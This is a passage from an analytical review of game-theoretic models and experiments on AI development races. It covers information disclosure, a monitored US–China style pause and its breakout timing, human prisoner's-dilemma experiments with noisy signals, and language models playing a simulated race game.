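In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm responds to news about what its rival has done. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published as a journal article in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman instead studied how a race changes when teams know each other's ability. They describe a single contest between teams that want to build the first powerful AI.

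Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more to winning the race than reducing safety does.

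Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, not even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's capability. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
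| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. Since the strongest team wins, the winner takes risks only if all the teams are weak, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are very capable. Close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, so openness is usually more dangerous. The exception is a race with low enmity in which capability matters little, as in the fourth row.

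More competitors strengthen the case against openness in this model. With full enmity and μ = 8, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk under public information from 12 to 27 percent, because another team is more likely to be close behind the leader. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk stays at about 2 percent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the number of firms matters. Above a critical market size, firms in its model race towards artificial general intelligence even though they expect to lose by achieving it.

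Complete ignorance is the safest situation in every row, but it is not a realistic policy. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this state, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies that sell AI systems and compare them on shared tests know much more about their relative positions.

### When openness about capability helps

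In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and if their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. Suppose two states are evenly matched and one gives up a tenth of the maximum possible safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52 percent if m is 1, and to 65 percent if m is 6. When m is low, giving up safety brings little advantage and states mostly work safely. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a line of research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end or when the technology refines an existing one.

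Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects in this model. States that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, because the laggard sees that cutting corners won't be enough to win. States that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, which has high enmity, public information is safer than private information while m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. As a lead becomes less decisive, close rivals who can see each other's capabilities quickly become more careful. A weak state that can't see its rival's capabilities keeps taking risks for longer, since it still hopes its rival is weak too.

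Openness does not always do much harm, even when leads are decisive. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' contest. Their formulas give a risk of 49 percent in the same example, whether information is public or private. If capabilities varied more, openness would be clearly worse, as the table above shows for high values of μ.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States could not check this, believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing its true capability. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, however, showed the United States that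 a close rival had just moved ahead, and the American programme sped up. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and did not set off a race with its rivals.

One or two cases for each situation can show that the mechanism is plausible, but not how often it operates. They also show how hard states competed, while the model is about how many precautions they skipped. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is closer to what the model describes. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As the estimates narrowed and success looked nearer, American scientists began to conceal their results and went ahead with less checking. This fits the prediction that a more decisive race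 is more dangerous, although the war was also growing more intense.

### Why the results are compatible

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each competitor chooses its level of safety once, without seeing what the other chooses. Neither can respond to the other's unsafe work, so information cannot support reciprocity. A competitor that knows its rival's capability learns only how much it would gain by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm holds back because it expects its rival to see what it does and respond. Better information can therefore increase the danger when competitors cannot respond to each other and reduce it when they can.

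Both groups recognise this limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that information would play a different role where agreements are possible, because each state could then make its conduct depend on the other's. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams keep their capabilities private in some situations, but add that secrecy can interfere with the trust an agreement needs.

In practice, however, observing conduct is hard to separate from observing capability. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms see each other's deployed capability and work out from it whether the other has kept to the agreed pace. Real companies could use published test scores in the same way, but they would also learn how close the race is. Two rivals that know they are level are in the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whereas joint pacing begins from that position in the pacing model,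 because a firm there can respond to a sprint before its rival benefits from it.

Whether firms should reveal their capabilities therefore depends on timing. In a long race, this information can support reciprocity by exposing a sprint. Near the end of a short race, when a response may come too late, learning that the race is close increases the temptation to sprint and has no offsetting benefit.

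An inspector could reduce this problem by reporting only whether each side has kept to an agreed limit. In a monitored pause between two states, for example, inspectors might confirm that neither is training larger models but keep the capabilities of existing models confidential. If the agreement instead let the laggard catch up while the leader waited, inspectors would have to establish who is ahead and by how much, and the leader would have to let its rival know.

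## A model of a monitored pause between two states

Two states that pause AI development may keep adding computer chips. Their AI systems stop improving, but the computing power available for a secret restart grows, so each state has less and less time to respond if the other cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long a voluntary pause could last under these conditions. In the main example it lasts just under 19 months, though this result depends heavily on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration.

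### Why a halted leader stays ahead

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. In the simplest version, its own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

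ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months,

where G is the gap at the halt, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

Suppose a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up with a halted leader. The formula then implies that about 80 percent of its initial progress comes from diffusion. The follower closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months. The remaining 31 percent takes another six months because by then it has little left to learn from the leader.

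Both inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and China's catch-up time at about a year. The size of the lead is plausible, since Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with gaps of four to 14 months. The catch-up time is a judgement that nobody has been able to test, because the American companies have never halted.

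In the full model, research also speeds up as computing power grows. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats later in the pause starts from the same place but works faster. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.61 months if it starts a year later and 5.74 months if it starts two years later, although the visible gap between the two states has not changed. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme.

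### What an agreement has to satisfy

Gan gives both states the same payoffs.

| Outcome for a state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both states pause | 2.5 |
| Both states race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These numbers come from valuing survival at 1 for each state and strategic control at another 4, which the two expect to share equally unless one breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state.

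This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both states race. While a state is cheating, monitoring produces findings at random times, at an average rate of m per month. If a finding arrives within the response window of w months, the other state restarts, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because 1.0 is better than the 0.6 that state would get by staying paused.

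A state that secretly advances is therefore taking a gamble. It escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw), so its expected payoff is

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)).

Monitoring deters the gamble if this is no more than the 2.5 from pausing. The chance of detection within the window must then be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 percent. The same ratio of payoffs appears in the lag condition for repeated games. In terms of the monitoring rate, deterrence requires

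m ≥ 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

Each state must also prefer a monitored pause to a race. Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27m, and before that loss a pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The rate needed to deter cheating, 0.383/w, is within this limit only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each state's payoff by 1.8, so both would rather race.

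### Deterrence and assurance

A 32 percent chance of detection deters cheating because a state that is caught loses more than it would gain by succeeding. But if a state tried to break out anyway, it would have a 68 percent chance of success. It might try because its leaders valued control more than they do in the model, or because they thought they could evade the inspectors.

Deterrence therefore depends on what the potential cheater stands to gain and lose, while assurance depends on how much risk the other state will tolerate. To limit the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent, the monitoring rate m must be at least ln(10)/w, which is six times the rate needed for deterrence. At the start of the pause, monitoring at this rate would cost each state 5.2, but each gains only 1.5 from the agreement. The most monitoring that the two states would pay for gives a 49 percent chance of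 detection at the start, which falls to 32 percent by month 18.9. The price of monitoring would have to fall by about 71 percent before they would pay for a 90 percent chance, even at the start.

Late detection adds nothing to either. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if inspectors discover a prohibited training run only after the other side has finished it and copied the model, their finding is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning.

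### How long cooperation lasts

The next table shows how Gan's result changes with the terms of the agreement and the growth of computing power.

| Change to the main example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
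| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Both states do matched safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

The example is a planned pause of 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little time remains before the scheduled restart for a breakout to succeed and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, even the initial 12-month window is too short to sustain cooperation.

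Under matched safety research, the follower commits to as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors check this too. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Reducing the 10 percent risk in the payoffs by the same proportion raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6 without making a breakout more attractive. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises the price of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

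None of these dates is close to the five years of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause between the United States and China.

Even when cooperation is possible, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. A state that expects its rival to race gets 1.0 by racing too. If it pauses instead, it gets 1.0 if a finding arrives in time and 0.6 otherwise, an average of about 0.73 at the minimum level of monitoring. Better monitoring raises this average toward 1.0 but never above it.

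### How the assumptions move the result

Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. If control were worth 6 instead of 4, cooperation would end at about month 12 under the same formulas. The timing also depends on how control is divided. If the leader could expect 55 percent of it in an open race, the follower would gain less from pausing and cooperation would end at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would end at month 2.9.

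The risks behind the payoffs are also much lower than those in Gan's simulations, where a race from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, a state whose rival cheats would rather keep pausing than join the race, so monitoring can't deter cheating because no retaliation would follow. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, until the threat to restart becomes credible at month 6.1. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the states gain so little from pausing that cooperation fails almost immediately.

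Findings in the model are always true. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) explains why a detection rate alone cannot describe a real inspection system. An inspector who accused states on any evidence at all would catch every violation but also accuse every compliant state. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a false finding will end a pause that both states are keeping. Pausing is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and by Gan's formulas cooperation ends at about month 8 instead of month 18.9.

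False findings also make it harder to decide how to respond. If a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is cheating, and the system detects 32 percent of cheats but wrongly accuses 10 percent of compliant states, a finding raises the chance of guilt to only about 14 percent. O'Neill shows that a better system can even leave an inspector less sure that an accusation is right, because the inspector knows that the system makes its rival less likely to risk cheating. A month spent checking the evidence would count as a month's delay in restarting, and that delay alone would bring the end of cooperation forward to month 14.8.

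Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not what it reveals to a rival, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If this security risk grows with the amount of monitoring, it has the same effect in the model as a higher monitoring cost, and the agreement fails from the start once that cost is 74 percent above Gan's figure. Daley adds that better analysis of monitoring data would improve spying as well as detection, for instance by showing how quickly a state could mobilise its chips. Lowering the cost of monitoring might therefore extend a pause by less than the table suggests.

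In the main example, the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. But the leader's secret programme would benefit from extra chips too. If the leader needs only as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, cooperation ends at month 12.4. If it has to complete the 18-month path to AI that outperforms the best human experts, cooperation still ends at month 18.9.

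The response window is shorter still when the states are more alike. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months through its own research alone. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement could never begin at Gan's price, though it could at half that price.

Gan probably makes the pause look too fragile by treating the follower's breakout as decisive as soon as the follower overtakes the frozen leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full 36 months still loses the race. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and the leader restarts with far more research capacity and finishes first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, monitoring would have to deter only the leader, and by Gan's formulas it could do so until month 22.8.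 The shorter limit is appropriate if a state could use a temporary lead to do lasting damage, for example in a military attack.

The pause in the main example has a time limit because computing power grows. If the states stopped adding chips, the follower's catch-up time would not shrink and the pause would not expire. *AI Breakout Time* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting a pause's restrictions so that a cheater would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. This could mean capping the number of chips or even deleting the most advanced existing models. A cap on chips would also reduce a danger raised by the AI Futures Project, that chips left idle during an agreement could make progress extremely fast once it ended. But inspectors would have to track the chips as well as how the states use them.

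### Restraint from self-interest

Roussel and colleagues obtain restraint without any monitoring, in their model of a single choice between pausing and racing. Let C be the cost of losing control of superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1. It falls on both states whoever causes the disaster. For equally capable states and the model's 15 percent risk from racing, their formulas make a mutual pause stable when

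C ≥ (W/0.3)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1,

and make pausing the better choice even against a racing rival when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.3)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

If the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9, and the states play an assurance game between them. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

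*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), another LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion from simpler payoffs. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10 percent turns the race into an assurance game.

In Gan's payoffs, a catastrophe destroys what a state has but never leaves it worse off than having nothing. Adding a further loss from catastrophe brings the two models closer. If that loss exceeds 2, a state would rather wait than join a race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Cheating remains tempting until the loss exceeds 7, when a breakout becomes worth less than a mutual pause. Monitoring therefore cannot sustain the agreement when the loss is between 2 and 7.

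This gap does not appear between equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model, because a second racer adds little danger there. With σ at 0.1, the risk is about 12 percent if one state races and 15 percent if both do. In Gan's example, a second racer doubles the risk from 20 to 40 percent. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore favours a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, but in Gan's it can first make retaliation too frightening to threaten. Which model is more accurate depends on whether the first superintelligence would end the danger from the losing programme, which nobody knows.

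Roussel and colleagues argue that the cost governments perceive is rising, and point to expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but it does not show that any government considers losing control worse than losing the race. Their model also leaves out time. They expect that in a longer game, pausing would make sense only until further safety work was worth less to a state than getting ahead of its rival.

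## Experiments with people and with language models

All of these models rest on an assumption about how a developer or state responds when it discovers that its rival has cheated. Economists have tested how people respond by paying volunteers to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and varying how well the players could see each other's moves. Players often keep cooperating even when the signals they receive are quite noisy, partly because they overlook some of the bad ones. In an experiment on an AI race, people responded to unsafe work with unsafe work of their own, but they could see everything their rival did.

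### A shared signal that gets noisier

In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009), 240 volunteers at Ohio State University played in pairs. Each player earned 25 points in a round if both cooperated and 16 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 28 and the partner 15. Each round had a one-in-ten chance of being the last, so d was 0.9.

In most versions the players could not see each other's moves. After each round, both saw a number that averaged 20 if they had both cooperated, 18 if one had cheated and 16 if both had. Aoyagi and Fréchette added random errors of different sizes to this number. Suppose a player had treated any number of 18 or less as an alarm. The second and third columns of the table show how often that alarm would have gone off for each size of error. The last two columns give the share of the possible gain from cooperation,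 where 0 percent means both players always cheat and 100 percent means both always cooperate.

| Version | Alarms when both cooperated | Alarms when one cheated | Most the theory allows | What players achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Small error | 7% | 50% | 95% | 77% |
| Medium error | 30% | 50% | 49% | 70% |
| Large error | 41% | 50% | 0% | 47% |
| No number shown | – | – | 0% | 27% |
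| Moves visible, new partner every round | – | – | 0% | 42% |

The players did gradually worse as the signal got noisier. With medium errors, an alarm set at 18 would have gone off after almost a third of the rounds in which both players cooperated, yet they still achieved 70 percent of the possible gain. The theoretical limit was 49 percent, assuming that both players use the same strategy and make no mistakes. With large errors, they did about as well as people who met a new partner in every round and so had no future cooperation to protect. They did worst when they learned nothing about their partner. Repeated-game theory predicts that reciprocity cannot deter cheating in that case, and the players cooperated no more than strangers did.

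These differences took time to appear. Players earned about the same in all six versions in their first game, but by the third game earnings differed between versions. By the last game, 85 percent of players opened by cooperating in the three versions with the best information, compared with 41 percent in the other three. People learned through practice how much cooperation was possible with the information they had. AI developers may get only one race, so their early behaviour could look more like the volunteers' first game than their last.

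Hardly anyone seems to have used grim trigger. In most versions, the strategy that best fits the data is to cooperate if the latest number is above a fixed cut-off and cheat if it is below. This works like tit-for-tat with imperfect information about what the other player did. When the number contained no errors, people who had just cooperated did so again 94 percent of the time if their partner had cooperated too, and 43 percent of the time if their partner had cheated.

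### Private signals and leniency

Rival developers often have separate sources of information about each other, so neither knows what the other has heard. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) compared three kinds of monitoring in a repeated game played by 206 people at New York University. One group saw their partner's moves exactly. A second group saw a signal about each player's move that was wrong 10 percent of the time, and both partners saw both signals. In the third group, each player saw only the signal about the other player's move, with the same error rate. The payoffs and the one-in-ten chance that the game ended after each round were the same in all three groups.

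Aoyagi and colleagues call a strategy lenient if it does not always retaliate after a single bad signal, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after punishing. The cooperation rates in the first two rows come from the last four games of each session.

| | Exact view | Shared noisy signals | Private noisy signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
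| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a good signal | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Players with a lenient strategy | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Players with a forgiving strategy | 46% | 53% | 45% |

Players with private signals cooperated as often as those who saw everything. This is surprising because theory implies that players who expect their partner to cooperate should ignore bad private signals. But after a bad signal, the volunteers' cooperation rate fell from 92 to 47 percent.

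That response was strong enough to make cheating unattractive. Cheating on a cooperative partner brought an extra 8 points but raised the chance that the partner would see a bad signal from 10 to 90 percent. At the average response rates in the table, the cheater could expect to lose about 10 points in the next round alone, even after allowing for the chance that the game had ended. The averages mix players with very different strategies, so a cheater might have lost much more against one partner and nothing against another.

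Noise also changed which strategies people used. When players saw each other's moves exactly, the most common strategies were always cheating (31 percent of players), tit-for-tat (18 percent) and grim trigger (12 percent). With private signals, 27 percent still always cheated, but tit-for-tat fell to 8 percent and grim trigger to 1 percent. About 20 percent kept a running score, which rose with each good signal and fell with each bad one, and cooperated unless the score was negative. Another 10 percent used a form of grim trigger that took effect only after three bad signals in a row.

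Leniency makes sense when signals are unreliable. If a partner cooperates in nine rounds out of ten and signals are wrong one time in ten, a bad signal is as likely to be an error as real cheating. The estimated rise in lenient strategies from 33 to 51 percent could be due to chance, but a direct comparison of players' reactions to their first bad signal shows a clear difference. In the later published version, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the damage noise does to cooperation.

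An observer can also see a move correctly when the move was a mistake, as when a company orders a safety test and its staff fail to run it. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied this by sometimes changing the moves players had chosen. People cooperated much more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium. In those games, the successful strategies didn't retaliate for a first offence, and many were also forgiving. A database of replications kept by FORRT, a group that promotes open research, lists one replication of the study, from 2016, as successful.

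The conditionally safe strategy in the race models of Han and colleagues lacks this leniency. Developers who behaved like the volunteers would often let a first false alarm pass and so avoid the cycle of retaliation. But they would need to know roughly how reliable their information was. Aoyagi and colleagues told their players the error rate and showed them every real move after each game, whereas rivals in an AI race would have neither kind of information.

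Cooperation was much more fragile in groups whose members changed partners. Aoyagi and colleagues describe experiments in which players met a different member of a small group in each round and saw only what their current partner did. In theory, the threat that cheating would spread through the group could have kept everyone cooperating, but cooperation broke down in all but very small groups. A player who had been cheated could only retaliate against the next partner, who was usually innocent.

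### Speed, punishment and the price of information

Evidence on late information is more limited. Aoyagi and Fréchette mention an experiment by Cason and Khan (1999) in which members of a group could contribute to a common fund. Members received exact information about each other's past choices, either immediately or after a delay, and contributions did not differ significantly between the two conditions. However, a contribution game does not reproduce the end of an AI race, where delay should do the most harm.

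Quick reactions normally support cooperation by shortening the time in which a cheater can profit, but they may not help when players can't observe their rivals accurately. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, had players act as firms that could keep prices high by limiting output, and varied how long they had to wait before changing it. When the players saw only a noisy price, quick reactions no longer helped them collude. A firm that can respond at once may start punishing its rivals after too few signals. The finding supports Sugaya and Wolitzky's theoretical result that shorter rounds do not improve cooperation when each round also yields less evidence. It suggests that faster reports on a rival AI developer would be of little use unless they were also accurate.

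Errors also affect sanctions. *Self governance in noisy social dilemmas* reports that in earlier experiments, when everyone could see exactly what each member had contributed, people would pay to punish free riders, and this promoted cooperation. When information was imperfect, much more of the punishment fell on the wrong people. The option to punish then helped cooperation less, and sometimes reduced it. These experiments suggest that the sanctions modelled by Han and colleagues, which never fall on a safe developer, would be much less effective if developers had to rely on rumours about each other.

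The players in the experiments on noisy signals received their information free, but a developer would have to pay for much of what it learned. In one laboratory market, patients could pay to have their doctor's work checked, and a doctor caught cheating had to pay a fine. Undertreatment and overcharging both fell, and the threat of a check was enough to deter cheating even when checks were expensive. This result is encouraging for regulation but is weaker evidence about reciprocity, because the fine deterred cheating without any retaliation by the patient.

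### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han, applies these methods to a race between two AI companies. The analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who each played one race against another volunteer. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds per race.

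The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied split it. Players earned only 0.6 to 2.4 units per round, so this was a short race. A player who won or tied after working unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe rounds, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Under these rules, two players who always worked safely would each earn 59 units in an average race. Two who always worked unsafely could each expect about 61 units if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. Mutual safety was clearly better for both players at the two higher risk levels.

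From the second round onwards, the volunteers chose unsafe development more than half the time at every level of maximum risk: in 64 percent of rounds at 10 percent risk, and in 56 percent at both 60 and 90 percent. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the hypothesis that people would work more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the results did not support it. They had also expected people who liked gambling to take more risks in the race. To measure that liking, they had players choose one of six lotteries beforehand, but the choice did not predict how often players worked unsafely.

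Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, after players in the first two groups had behaved differently from what the original model predicted. Its higher rate of unsafe work is weak evidence that people respond to risk. Sixty-nine percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group, and the difference in unsafe work between these groups is no longer statistically significant in analyses that control for nationality and other characteristics.

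The evidence of reciprocity comes from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. A player's odds of working unsafely were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had worked unsafely in the previous round as if the rival had worked safely. For example, a player with a 45 percent chance of working unsafely after a rival's safe move would have a chance of about 60 percent after an unsafe one. These figures apply to a player who had just worked safely and was in an average position in the race. Simpler versions of the analysis put the ratio at 2.3 to 2.4.

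The size of this effect is uncertain. In the type of statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, the factor is only about 1.3 and falls just short of statistical significance. That model accounts for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout the race, so the factor reflects only the additional response to the latest move. It may therefore miss some reciprocity, because players paired at random could have become unsafe by responding to each other's earlier moves. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as the causal effect of a single move.

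The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe work is weaker, although the paper takes its title from this effect. When both players had just worked safely, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of working unsafely by about a third. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just worked unsafely against a safe rival, the estimate is that those further ahead were more likely to work unsafely again. These data do not firmly establish that developers who fall behind cut corners, though they may well do so.

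Everyone in the experiment saw the rival's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The study therefore shows that people reciprocate when they can see what their rival does, but it did not test what happens when they cannot. Even with all this information, and at a maximum risk of 90 percent, where conditional safety is the only equilibrium among the strategies in the paper's model, players worked unsafely more often than not. A player who responds to unsafe work by also working unsafely helps unsafe work spread, and the volunteers had no chance to learn from the result because they played only one race.

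A setback in this race also hurt only the player who suffered it. Players might be more cautious if a disaster harmed both of them, or people outside the race. To measure the value of peer observation directly, an experimenter would have to hide each player's moves from the other in some pairs, or report them late or with errors, while keeping the rest of the race the same.

### Language models in the same race

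Language models can play such games cheaply and in many variations. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play Fernández Domingos and Han's race game. Copies of the same model played both companies. Each copy received a description of the race so far before each move, and a separate program calculated the results.

The table gives the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds and, in its last column, a measure of reciprocity. To calculate this measure, Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each choice from the player's own last move, the rival's last move, the gap between the companies, the maximum risk and the round number. They then estimated how much of the prediction depended on the rival's last move.

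| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano worked unsafely almost as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move. Its average alone would make it look like a better substitute for human players than it was. Claude Sonnet 5 was much safer than people, but its choices depended on its rival's last move about as much as people's did.

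The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading, as Pham and colleagues point out. The model worked unsafely in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when the risk was high. Because both copies did the same, the rival's last move indicated little beyond the level of risk. Claude Opus 5's overall rate of unsafe work, one-third, implies that it was also mostly safe at 60 percent. This is close to the pattern that would maximize the two players' combined earnings. The evolutionary model of the race, at its main setting, predicts unsafe work in 99, 98 and 2 percent of rounds at the low, middle and high levels of risk. Neither the people nor Claude Opus 5 followed that prediction.

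People also varied far more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. GPT-5-nano followed one of three patterns in 95 percent of its games, and Claude Opus 5 used only two. A simulation with copies of one model would therefore miss much of what happens when a cautious player meets an aggressive one.

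Pham and colleagues gave language models a short description of the company's executive, varying the executive's willingness to take risks across six levels. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the rate of unsafe work by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for gambling was almost unrelated to how they played. The description works as an instruction to the model, so the researcher who writes it largely determines how safe the simulated company is.

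### Races between more than two companies

Each race in the human experiment had only two companies. Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races between three, four or five companies, using OpenAI's two small models.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of rivals grew. GPT-5.4-nano worked unsafely only about 55 percent of the time against a single rival, but comparing that figure with those for larger groups is unreliable because the payoffs and the length of the prompt change with the number of companies. The evolutionary models predict that extra competitors make unsafe work more likely to spread, but ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size are too few to confirm or refute this.

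GPT-5-nano worked unsafely 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano's rates barely differed, at 84 and 87 percent. When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's executive as fond of risk, the leaders were instead the least safe. Pham and colleagues think this happened because companies that often work unsafely are more likely to be in the lead, not because leading made them careless.

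### What simulated players can stand for

A model can give sensible-looking answers without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time, and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. Larger models probably make fewer such errors, but Pham and colleagues did not give them the same test.

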